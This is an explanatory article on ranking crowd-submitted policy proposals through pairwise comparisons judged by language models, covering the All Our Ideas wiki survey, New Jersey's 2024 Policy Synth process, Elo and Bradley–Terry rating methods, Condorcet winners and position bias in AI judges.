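# Ranking crowd-submitted policy proposals by pairwise comparison when AI agents are the judges

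## How crowds came to rank policy ideas in pairs, and where AI agents entered

Pairwise comparison ranks a long list by showing raters two items at a time and asking which is better. Some governments use it in public consultations to rank what can be hundreds of policy ideas. Participants make as many comparisons as they like, so nobody has to read the whole list, and software combines their answers into one ranking. Since 2023, some of the raters have been large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

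A *proposal* is a short text in which a member of the crowd recommends a policy. A *judge* is a language model that compares two proposals, and a *verdict* is its answer on one pair (the first, the second or a tie). An *AI agent* is a judge that also has a persona, a memory, search tools, or a particular person to represent.

### The pairwise wiki survey

People ranked ideas in pairs before AI agents did. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) described a format that they had already put online as a free website, All Our Ideas. They wanted something between a questionnaire, whose answers are easy to count but limited to those a researcher thought of, and an interview, whose answers are open but hard to count. Their survey has a single question. A respondent sees two ideas, picks one or clicks "I can't decide", and gets another pair. Respondents can also add their own ideas at any point,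 and later respondents vote on the ones the organiser approves.

The software picks the pairs. It favours those with few votes, so ideas added later can catch up with ideas that were there from the start.

Comparing ideas in pairs is useful partly because it forces people to prioritise. On an ordinary rating form, a respondent can mark everything as excellent, which is not much help to a city with a fixed budget. Pairs also suit volunteers, because one person can answer two questions and another two hundred, and both contributions count. In the two consultations that Salganik and Levy studied, requiring exactly ten answers per person would have thrown away about three quarters of the data. Respondents also cannot choose which pairs they see, so a campaigner has to click through a lot of other people's ideas before her own comes up. That protection has limits, though. In an earlier survey,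 the researchers caught someone repeatedly clicking "I can't decide" until a favourite appeared, and the site now leaves out of its scores any vote that comes straight after a skip.

In October 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office posted 25 ideas for "a greener, greater New York City" on the site. Over about four months, 1,436 respondents gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas, 244 of which the office accepted. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents. The top idea was a ban on fracking in the city's watershed. City staff told the researchers that they would have written something vaguer about protecting the watershed. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample of New Yorkers, so the ranking describes only their preferences.

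The live site scores each idea from 0 to 100 with a simple formula:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

An idea's score is its win rate, the percentage of its comparisons that it wins, with a little smoothing for ideas that have few votes. An idea with no votes starts at 50, and one with 30 wins and 10 losses scores about 74. The AI systems below instead use Elo ratings, chess-style scores that change after each comparison by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was.

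### New Jersey, 2024

The best-documented case involving both people and AI agents comes from New Jersey. Governor Phil Murphy set up a task force on artificial intelligence in October 2023, and one of its working groups had to advise on jobs. The group asked workers about generative AI using All Our Ideas, by then a project of the Icelandic non-profit Citizens Foundation. It then looked for policies using Policy Synth, a toolkit of AI agents that Citizens Foundation developed with The GovLab, a governance research group.

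Before any worker voted, Policy Synth ran thousands of web searches and pulled claims out of hundreds of white papers, and AI helped turn them into short statements about what generative AI might do to work. The New Jersey AI Task Force told the governor in its final report that labour economists oversaw this process, and told voters on the voting page that human experts had edited the language. The final list had 96 statements. Citizens Foundation tends to call them all "concerns", but 37 were opportunities.

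In *Murphy Administration Seeks NJ Worker Input on Generative AI* (2024), the New Jersey Governor's Office invited the state's private-sector workers to anonymously judge statements about generative AI. Over three weeks, 2,200 of them gave nearly 68,000 responses, about 31 each. Almost all of the 50 highest-ranked statements described harm, and the top one was that privacy law would struggle to keep up with AI surveillance. The Task Force acknowledged that this was not a representative survey.

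The official question put to these workers called for a forecast: which effect on the workforce would be *bigger* over the next five years. But the New Jersey Office of Innovation, in *AI and You* (2024), told participants to pick the option they thought "more important". Someone who expects a great deal of automation but cares most about surveillance could answer the two questions differently. The 96 statements the workers ranked were all effects, not policies. Policy Synth wrote the remedies and produced the first ranking of them.

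Its agents produced 1,101 ideas for the 15 problem areas that came out of the workers' vote, and 1,451 for another 20 areas that the toolkit had found by searching the web. Citizens Foundation now describes the project as turning the workers' "top 20" concerns into policy solutions, but in the Task Force's own figures the 20 areas came from the web search, not the vote. The agents also did the first round of judging. Citizens Foundation's *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024) reports that the solutions evolved over several generations and had pros, cons and Elo ratings before people reviewed them.

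After that, people took over again. The working group chose eight priority areas, which *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (Citizens Foundation, 2025) describes as the ones that appeared on both lists. The group took the top five solutions in each area, then merged and trimmed these 40 into a handful of recommendations, including more AI training in education and a system for monitoring the labour market.

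The process reduced 2,552 ideas to 40, but the Task Force did not explain what put a solution in the top five. If the working group read down from the top of the Elo list, the AI agents' verdicts determined which ideas the humans considered and eliminated more than 98% of the total. If workshop participants and experts really "reviewed and voted on every output", as Citizens Foundation puts it, the agents' ranking may hardly have mattered. The published accounts do not show which of these happened.

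Citizens Foundation also overstates what came of the workers' vote. It lists free AI training for public servants among the outcomes that followed, but the state launched that training in early July 2024, before the vote opened.

### How Policy Synth's agents rank solutions

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence*, by the toolkit's designers, Bjarnason, Gambrell and Lanthier-Welch (2024), explains the ranking in some detail. Most of the toolkit's agents consist of a language model with fixed instructions and one narrow task. Some search the web for solutions to a stated problem. Others remove duplicates or write pros and cons for each candidate solution. A voting agent then compares the candidates two at a time.

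The AI judge is told that it is an expert in ranking solutions and asked which of two is "more important and practical". It may answer "One", "Two" or "Neither", and does not have to give a reason. In the published example, the problem is persistent political instability. Candidate one combines civic education, institutional reform and digital services. Candidate two is participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a local budget. Each candidate is presented with its leading pro and leading con, and the answer is "One".

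Each verdict adjusts the Elo ratings of the two solutions compared. The ratings then feed a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Highly rated solutions survive into the next generation, where a language model merges some of them in pairs and rewrites others at random, and the voting agent compares the offspring. The designers show results after 15 and 30 generations. The verdicts have more influence here than in a one-off ranking, because a judge that favours one kind of proposal will both raise its ranking and increase its numbers in later generations.

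Bjarnason and colleagues argue that a model, like a person, handles two items better than a list of a hundred. They use the same pairwise voting method to rank search queries and problem statements.

Humans can step in at several points. An organiser can rewrite the voting agent's instructions (to favour quick fixes, say), edit the output of any stage, or switch off a problem outside the organiser's remit. People can also vote on pairs themselves through All Our Ideas. StandardLaw's *Policy Synth*, a copy of the project's code repository, describes a design in which both humans and AI rank the solutions and the human ranking counts for more. Human involvement is optional, though, and the designers have also run the whole chain for 5 to 20 days with people writing only the problem statement. Citizens Foundation says in *100% open source* that it used a package including the pairwise Elo ranking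 in New Jersey, but this does not show how the state's working group configured it.

The designers' own test checked whether Policy Synth finds the ideas experts recommend, but not whether it ranks the right solutions on top. In 2023 they took expert recommendations on two threats to American elections and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rate how fully Policy Synth's solutions covered them. At least one solution got full marks for 8 of the 14 recommendations on misuse of the legal system, and for 10 of the 13 on election violence. This is decent evidence that the toolkit finds many of the ideas experts find, though somewhat weaker because a language model did the marking. Testing the order would require a *human reference ranking*, the order people produce when they judge the same items. Bjarnason and colleagues left the comparison of AI and human evaluations to a later experiment,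 and the New Jersey vote doesn't provide a reference ranking because the workers and the agents were ranking different things.

### Three jobs for an AI rater

Even if a human ranking were available, one would still need to know which people should have been asked, and that depends on what the AI rater is meant to do.

Policy Synth's voting agent is an **assessor of merit**. It picks the better proposal in each pair and represents nobody. At a minimum, it should give the same verdict when shown the same pair again. It should also produce few *cycles*, which are sets of three proposals in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that no order fits all three verdicts. If merit runs along a single scale, at least one verdict in every cycle must be wrong. But a judge that always chose the longer text would never produce a cycle, and its ranking would be worthless. Showing that a ranking is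 correct requires evidence from outside the judge, such as a careful ranking by experts or a record of which policies worked. Salganik and Levy faced the same difficulty with people, because researchers can test whether respondents are consistent but rarely have a gold standard for attitudes.

An agent can instead be a **stand-in for a particular person**. It receives a description of someone, or some of their past choices, and has to answer as they would. Researchers attempted roughly this in an experiment on Brazilians' policy preferences. If the person detests cycle lanes, a good stand-in votes against a cycle-lane proposal regardless of its merit. A reliable agent reproduces the person's own answers, including their quirks and contradictions, on pairs it has not seen. Perfect agreement is not a sensible target, because people change their minds between one sitting and the next.

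In the remaining role, an AI agent acts as a **member of a simulated public**. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a version in which a language model plays a set of "virtual stakeholders". Each stakeholder evaluates a draft policy against its own key concerns and suggests improvements, the model accepts the suggestions that raise overall satisfaction, and the process repeats. RAND's researchers tried this on a strategy for reducing violent crime and got a draft that was more detailed and closer to the evidence than the one they got by asking for a strategy directly. The stakeholders were revising a text rather than ranking a list, but they could easily vote on pairs instead. Because they don't correspond to real individuals, no single verdict can be checked against a real person's answers. Their combined votes, however, must split in about the same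 proportions as the real public's, and the resulting ranking must match the one that a random sample of the population would give. New Jersey's 2,200 participants would be a shaky benchmark for this because they were volunteers, not a random sample.

The usual measure of how closely two rankings match is a *rank correlation*, which is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. One common version, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four proposals make six pairs, so if the agents and the people agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

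The same figure can be good news or irrelevant, depending on whether the AI judge is meant to simulate voters or assess merit. Suppose an AI judge had ranked the fracking ban near the bottom of New York's list in 2010. It would have failed to simulate the voters on their favourite idea, but it might still have been right about the ban's merit, which the vote alone could not settle.

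## How verdicts become ratings

A formula turns the judges' verdicts into an ordered list. Different formulas can produce different lists from the same verdicts, so a proposal's rank depends on the formula as well as the judges' opinions.

The simplest formula is the win rate, which All Our Ideas uses in a smoothed form. If judges can declare ties, a tie counts as half a win. Win rate doesn't account for the strength of a proposal's opponents, so a proposal that wins six out of ten comparisons against the best ideas on the list gets the same score as one that wins six out of ten against the worst. Elo and the Bradley–Terry model both correct for this, in different ways.

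### Elo: one verdict at a time

Every proposal starts on the same Elo rating, often 1500. Before each comparison, the current ratings of the two proposals, R_A and R_B, give an expected score for A:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is roughly A's chance of winning, with a tie counting as half. After the verdict, A's rating moves:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A wins, ½ if it ties and 0 if it loses. The organiser picks the constant K. B's rating moves by the same amount as A's, in the opposite direction. With K = 32, a proposal gains 16 points for beating one with an equal rating, about 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher, and about 8 for beating one rated 200 points lower.

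Only differences between ratings mean anything. A proposal rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above, about 76%. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) points this out and recommends that organisers publish the gaps along with the ranks. From ranks alone, a reader can't tell whether first place leads second by 200 points or by two.

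### Bradley–Terry: all the verdicts at once

The Bradley–Terry model gives each proposal a fixed strength, θ, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

The idea is older than Elo. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The curve is the same as Elo's apart from the units. To convert, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses

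Elo scale = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

so one unit of θ is about 174 Elo points.

What differs is how the numbers are found. Elo adjusts two ratings after each verdict and moves on. Bradley–Terry takes the complete set of verdicts and looks for the strengths that make them most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood:

Σ [ y × log P(i beats j) + (1 − y) × log(1 − P(i beats j)) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and y is 1 if i won, 0 if j won and ½ for a tie. The model has only two outcomes, so counting a tie as half a win isn't strictly legitimate, but Butler and Whelan consider it good enough when the aim is only to estimate strengths (*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, 2000).

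At the maximum, each proposal's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The expected number is the sum of its chances of winning in each of its comparisons, so beating a strong opponent raises a proposal's strength more than beating a weak one.

Suppose X has been compared only with Y, and won 4 times out of 10. Y has beaten Z 9 times out of 10, and Z has beaten W 9 times out of 10. Win rate puts Z (50%) ahead of X (40%) because it doesn't account for the strength of their opponents. X lost narrowly to a very good proposal, while Z won mostly against a very bad one. Bradley–Terry accounts for this by multiplying the odds along the chain. X's odds against Y are 4 to 6 and Y's against Z are 9 to 1, so X's estimated odds against Z are 6 to 1, even though the two have never been compared.

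This correction only matters when proposals face different opposition. If every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry and win rate give the same order. Suppose A's fitted strength is higher than B's. Then A has a better chance than B against every other proposal, and a better than even chance against B itself, so A's expected wins are higher than B's. In the fitted model, each proposal's expected wins equal its actual wins, so A's actual wins are higher too. *Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions* credits Stob (1985) with a general version of this result. An organiser who compares every pair equally often can therefore rank by win rate.

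### The same verdicts in a different sequence

Elo has a peculiarity that the other two methods lack. Take three proposals, all starting at 1500 with K = 32, and suppose the verdicts form a cycle:

| After the verdict | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1500.0 | 1500.0 | 1500.0 |
| A beats B | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
| B beats C | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |
| C beats A | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 |

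Suppose A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A. Each proposal has one win and one loss, so the verdicts favour none of them, but Elo ranks them C, B, A. If the same cycle starts with B beating C, the order is A, C, B. If it starts with C beating A, the order is B, A, C. Each proposal therefore comes first once and last once, depending only on where the cycle starts. Bradley–Terry correctly gives all three the same strength.

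The gaps here are negligible, at about two points, but they grow with longer runs. Suppose a proposal wins five comparisons and loses five, all against opponents that stay at 1500. It finishes at about 1485 if the wins come first and about 1515 if the losses come first, a 30-point difference due entirely to the order of the results.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess. A player who lost five games in January and won five in June has probably improved, so the June games should count for more. *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why LMSYS, a research group, dropped this approach for its own ranking. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. LMSYS had rated the chatbots with Elo since the site opened, but the ratings were unstable. It first tried tuning K, then shuffled the votes into 1,000 random sequences and combined the results, and finally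 moved to Bradley–Terry. Elo suits players who keep changing and whose complete records are not available, but LMSYS had every vote on file and most of its chatbots did not change.

A policy proposal fits that description even better, because its text stays the same throughout the comparisons. When Policy Synth's genetic algorithm rewrites a solution, the result is a new text and needs its own rating. The judge, however, might change during a consultation, because the companies that host language models sometimes update them without notice. Sequential Elo would then give the newer judge's verdicts more weight, which is a poor way to handle the change.

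### Choosing K and rating latecomers

K sets how far one verdict moves a rating, and its value varies widely in practice. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which ranks language models separately for each user, sets K at 32. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks them by clinicians' preferences, sets it at 4. With K = 4, the final rating of the proposal with five wins and five losses differs by only about half a point depending on whether the wins or the losses come first.

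A small K makes ratings slow to change. An excellent proposal submitted in the last week may have time for only ten comparisons. If it beats ten opponents rated 1500, its rating rises by about 131 points at K = 32 but by less than 20 at K = 4. No value of K works well both for proposals with hundreds of comparisons and for those with ten.

Bradley–Terry has no K, but latecomers cause a different problem. A proposal that has won all three of its comparisons gets an infinite strength, because the likelihood keeps rising as θ rises, and one that has lost all three gets minus infinity. Ford proved in 1957, and Butler and Whelan restate, that finite strengths exist only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other.

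The usual remedy is a penalty on extreme strengths, which *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) mentions as a common choice for small samples. The size of the penalty matters when items have few comparisons. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* subtracts 0.01 × θ² for each item from the log-likelihood, which is harmless when items have many comparisons. With that penalty, a proposal with three wins over average opponents still gets a rating of about 2140, which means a 97.5% chance of beating an average proposal, more than three verdicts can support. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, as the All Our Ideas formula does, lowers the rating to about 1741 and the chance to 80%.

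With AI judges, a city can also solve this more directly by running more comparisons. When an idea arrives late, a language model can make another hundred comparisons in a few minutes, whereas the city cannot call its volunteers back to vote.

### Which pairs to compare

A round-robin, which compares every pair once, takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n proposals. Policy Synth's agents produced 1,101 ideas for the New Jersey workers' 15 problem areas, which would make 605,550 pairs. Ranking the 15 areas separately, at about 73 ideas each, would cut the total to about 40,000. Pairing proposals at random, with ten comparisons per proposal, would take about 5,500 for the whole list.

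Another option is the Swiss system, which chess clubs use when there are too many players for a round-robin. The first round pairs proposals at random, and each later round pairs proposals with similar records. For 1,101 proposals, the usual number of rounds is 11, or about 6,050 comparisons. Swiss pairing concentrates on comparisons whose outcome is in doubt, but it makes win rates misleading as ratings because proposals that do well meet harder opponents. Scoring by wins, ties and losses also produces at most 2R + 1 different scores after R rounds. With 11 rounds that is 23 scores, or nearly 50 proposals per score on average.

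*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) provides the best evidence on Swiss pairing by AI judges. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and compared the results with the human reviewers' scores. Elo with random pairing reached a rank correlation of 0.410 from about ten comparisons per paper. Swiss pairing with eight rounds reached 0.080, indistinguishable from zero.

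Coarse scores cannot be the whole explanation, because when Huang and Zhou had the same model give each paper a mark, it used only five different marks and still reached 0.422. They suggest that similar papers kept meeting each other in clusters, and that eight rounds were too few. The result also came from a single run, and when they repeated the experiment on all 11,513 scored submissions, Swiss was about as good as Elo at separating acceptable papers from weak ones. This is little evidence against Swiss pairing in general, but there is good reason not to rank by the Swiss win record when Bradley–Terry can take the strength of the opponents into account.

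Similarity-based pairing can cause problems even then. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) simulated tournaments among 20 players of known strength, four to a game, in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*. After 100 games, 4% of pairs had never met when line-ups were random, compared with 23% when line-ups were matched by strength. Bradley–Terry ratings recovered the true order about as well as a rival method did with random line-ups, but less well than that method with matched ones. Random pairing that favours proposals with few comparisons, similar to the method All Our Ideas uses, looks like the safer default.

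### How sure the ratings are

A proposal's rating is very imprecise after only ten verdicts. If its opponents are of equal and known strength, the 95% confidence interval is about 215 points either way after ten comparisons, 68 after 100, and 22 after 1,000. The New Jersey workers gave nearly 68,000 responses on 96 statements, so each statement appeared roughly 1,400 times, enough for an interval of about 18 points either way. In an AI-judged list with ten comparisons per proposal, most of the order in the middle is noise.

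Analysts usually get the interval from a bootstrap. They draw a new set of verdicts at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, fit the ratings again, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the resulting ratings. When LMSYS moved to Bradley–Terry, it found that chatbots with few votes got wider intervals, as they should. Its earlier intervals, from shuffled Elo, were too wide because they included noise from the shuffling. The site's later software, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, prints an interval beside every rating. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124, with an interval from 1118 to 1131.

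Intervals of this kind can be too narrow when the judge is an AI. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* notes that the standard fit treats every verdict as independent, but 20 verdicts from one model on the same question are far from independent. If the model favors confident prose, that bias affects all 20 verdicts, and the interval shrinks around the wrong number. Some researchers get more information from each question by using the model's probabilities instead of just its answers. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a version of Bradley–Terry that takes these probabilities as input, so that a 90% preference counts for more than a 55% one. This can reduce noise, but it doesn't correct a shared bias.

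The choice of which pairs to compare also adds uncertainty. In their large experiment, Huang and Zhou computed Elo rankings at 15 comparisons per paper, then added more comparisons to reach 25. The two rankings correlated at only 0.811, even though the second included all the verdicts used in the first. Huang and Zhou attribute much of the difference to which pairs happened to be selected. Rankings based on two entirely separate samples of pairs would presumably agree less.

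### Testing the methods on real votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared four rating methods on people's votes about language models. One dataset, from Chatbot Arena, had 57 models and 244,978 comparisons. These were spread very unevenly, with fewer than 1,000 for some models and more than 30,000 for one. The other dataset, SLAM, had 11 models and 2,858 comparisons, with between 501 and 529 per model. The methods were Elo, Bradley–Terry, a Markov chain method and Glicko. The Markov chain method is based on random walkers that tend to move from losers to winners. Glicko is related to Elo but stores an uncertainty with each rating. This uncertainty shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so a model's rating changes quickly at first and more slowly later.

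For each method, they checked whether the final ranking kept models 1, 2 and 3 in that order when most voters preferred model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3. They also measured how well ratings fitted on three quarters of the votes predicted the number of wins in the remaining quarter, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
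|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry preserved the order best in both datasets. On the SLAM votes, which were evenly spread, all the methods predicted about equally well. The Bradley–Terry ranking there had a 0.98 correlation with win rate, close to what the argument about balanced schedules implies. Elo's ranking had the lowest correlation with win rate, at 0.91.

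Surprisingly, Elo predicted the Arena votes best. Daynauth and colleagues think Bradley–Terry overrates models that win most of their comparisons, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This is hard to reconcile with the fitting method, which reproduces each model's total wins in the votes used to fit it, although it could still distribute those wins wrongly among opponents. The prediction score also appears to give a pair with a handful of votes the same weight as a pair with thousands, which would magnify errors where data are thin. Either way, the result isn't a strong reason to go back to Elo.

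Daynauth and colleagues don't recommend returning to Elo either. Its predictions were more sensitive to its settings than the other methods' predictions were to theirs. The best K was below the customary 32, and on SLAM, changing K from 3 to 5 reordered the models. They also report that shuffling doesn't fix the problem, since two models swapped places between two runs of 10,000 shuffles each, with scores ranging from 1425 to 1440.

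That last finding is somewhat suspect. At the K of 25 they used, a single run's rating might vary by about 50 points, so the average of 10,000 runs should be steady to within a point. A swing of more than ten points suggests that the software did not really average the shuffles. LMSYS reported stable scores from only 1,000 runs. Elo is probably fine when shuffled and properly averaged, but it is a roundabout way to approximate Bradley–Terry.

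Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets because its uncertainty term stops a new entry from rising to the top after a few lucky wins. They recommend Bradley–Terry for all other datasets. A consultation with late submissions will have uneven data if people do the voting. If AI agents are the judges, the organiser can even out the comparisons before fitting a model, which makes Bradley–Terry with a sensible penalty the natural choice.

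### When the favourite in every pair doesn't come first

Bradley–Terry has a limitation that more data cannot remove. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues give an example with five voters. Two rank three options A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two. This makes C the *Condorcet winner*, the option that wins every head-to-head contest, and many people would say that it has won.

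But A beats B by five votes to none, which gives A seven wins in ten comparisons to C's six. Because every pair was compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks by win rate and puts A first. The fitted model places A about 53 Elo points ahead of C and gives it a 58% chance of beating C, even though C won 60% of their comparisons. Lanctot and colleagues call the method that fails here "Elo", but they fit it to all the votes at once, so Bradley–Terry fails in the same way.

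Their alternative, Soft Condorcet Optimization, chooses ratings to minimise a different quantity:

loss = Σ N(a, b) × σ(θ_b − θ_a)

N(a, b) is the number of votes that put a ahead of b, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the ratings are well spread out, a vote adds almost nothing to the loss when it matches the ranking and almost 1 when it contradicts the ranking, so the loss is close to a count of contradicted votes. Under Bradley–Terry, however, the loss from a contradicted vote keeps growing with the gap between the ratings, so A's landslide over B strongly influences the ratings.

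The proof that this puts a Condorcet winner on top takes only a few lines. Let c be the Condorcet winner and b any other option. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the two terms for this pair add up to

N(b, c) + [N(c, b) − N(b, c)] × σ(θ_b − θ_c)

The bracket is c's margin of victory over b, which is positive, and σ(θ_b − θ_c) falls as θ_c rises. So raising c's rating lowers the loss in every pair that includes c and doesn't change it in any other pair. The ratings that minimize the loss must therefore put c at the top of the permitted scale.

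Finding those ratings is harder than proving things about them, because the loss can have several local minima and an algorithm may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on 12,680 sets of real preferences. It put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time in every size group up to 500 options, but only 56% of the time with more than 500. Large consultations are in that range, so a separate check for a Condorcet winner would be wise. It is simple if every pair has been compared, but may be impossible with sparse comparisons.

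C's first place is debatable. Three of the five voters like it best and the other two like it least. Nobody puts A lower than second, so an organiser looking for a compromise might well prefer A.

However, A leads C only because B is on the list, even though B loses to both. Without B, C beats A by three votes to two. Near-copies make this problem worse. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B on the list, the fitted ratings give A only a 63% chance of beating C. Crowds often submit near-copies, so Policy Synth's step for removing duplicates also affects the ratings of proposals that have no duplicates.

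### Is comparing in pairs worth it?

All of these methods start from verdicts on pairs. An AI judge could instead give each proposal a mark from 1 to 10. Bjarnason and colleagues wanted to avoid giving the model a long list, and marking proposals one at a time also achieves this.

Huang and Zhou tested this alternative on their conference papers. On the 232-paper sample, the direct marks correlated with the human scores at 0.422 and the Elo ratings at 0.410, a difference well within chance. But pairwise comparison looked far better at identifying the many papers that the humans had scored below 6, the study's cut-off for acceptance. Direct marking identified only 4.3% of these, because GPT-4o-mini's marks were generous, nearly all between 6 and 8. Elo identified 66.4%.

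Huang and Zhou then adjusted each method's cut-off on the full set of submissions so that it rejected the correct share of papers, and Elo's advantage disappeared. Agreement with the human decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.112 for direct marking and 0.079 for Elo. Pairwise comparison had produced scores that suited the original cut-off better, but it had not ranked the papers more accurately. Part of that better fit came from how the researchers stretched the Elo ratings to fill the range from 1 to 10.

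This counts against pairwise comparison for ranking proposals, because a consultation that wants the top five solutions in each area needs the right order more than accurate scores. Direct marking also needs fewer calls to the model. When Huang and Zhou gave it as many calls as Elo, five per paper, and averaged the marks, its correlation rose to 0.482.

Elo separates items that a marker would score the same, but its finer distinctions were no better here. GPT-4o-mini gave its highest mark to 87 of the 232 papers, so its marks alone could not determine a top 20. About 61% of those 87 deserved acceptance according to the human scores, compared with 55% of Elo's top 20.

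Huang and Zhou acknowledge that their comparison is slightly unfair to pairwise judging, because they used sequential Elo with K = 32 and a Bradley–Terry fit would have been stronger. Even so, on the 126 papers with usable citation records, Elo ratings tracked later citations slightly better than direct marks did (0.308 against 0.238). The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. With Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, neither direct marks nor Elo ratings had any real relation to the human scores. All three models in the study are well behind the best models of late 2026.

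Direct scores may also work less well for policy proposals than for conference papers. Conference reviewers share a scale and a rough idea of what a 6 means, but there is no established meaning of a 6 for a plan to retrain warehouse workers. This is a reason to prefer pairwise comparison, and an organiser can test it at low cost by having the same judge score a few hundred proposals directly, then checking the direct and pairwise rankings against people's choices.

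## How the order of presentation sways a verdict

The rating formulas assume that a verdict depends only on the two proposals. With an AI judge, it can also depend on which proposal comes first in the prompt. A model may pick a bus-lane plan over a tree-planting plan when the bus-lane plan comes first, then pick the tree-planting plan when the order is swapped. *Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour the text in a particular position, regardless of its content.

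*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias in Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with most judges favouring the answer shown first. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to ranking policy proposals. They had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 vote on 24 city projects in Zurich and found that the order of the list influenced the outcome.

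Order can affect people too. Yang and colleagues note that a ballot's arrangement can influence voters, and *DIAL* (2026) traces order effects in the Bradley–Terry model back to Davidson and Beaver in 1977. An organiser with both volunteers and AI judges could compare how order affects each group by giving them the same pairs in both orders.

### Flips and leans

The standard test presents each pair twice, with the texts swapped the second time. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the same text wins both times. When the winning text changes, the same slot has won both times, and a second measure records how often that is the first slot. Changes split evenly between the slots add noise but favour neither, whereas if they all favour the first slot, any proposal that appears there more often than its rivals has an unfair advantage.

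*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured both for 15 judges. The judges compared chatbots' answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a general test, and DevBench, a test of software development. The lean in the table runs from −1 (the judge always picks the first text) to 1 (it always picks the second).

| Judge | Same winner, MT-Bench | Lean, MT-Bench | Same winner, DevBench | Lean, DevBench |
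|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |

Swapping the order of the answers changed even the best judges' verdicts on nearly a fifth of MT-Bench pairs, mostly those where the answers were close in quality. Position bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost none on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench, where GPT-4 favoured the first. Position bias measured on chatbot answers is therefore a poor guide to position bias on policy proposals.

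Some of these flips are ordinary randomness. Shi and colleagues also ran a sample of prompts three times unchanged, and on MT-Bench Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its most common answer 96% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt therefore disagreed about 8% of the time, so randomness may explain nearly half of Claude's 18% flip rate. GPT-4o almost always gave the same answer, so nearly all of its 24% flip rate must come from the swap. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not due to random variation, which fits GPT-4o better than Claude.

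### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Small models can still be very inconsistent when the answers swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of 1,120 pairs of answers and found that the verdict failed to reverse properly for 25.3% of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. Picking one of the two answers at random would give a failure rate of 50%.

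The most extreme case is in *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where one of the 18 judges in the main dataset, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first text in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. *FiRE* (2026), which tested judges on machine translation, found that reasoning models were generally more consistent under swapping, but evidently an organiser can't rely on that.

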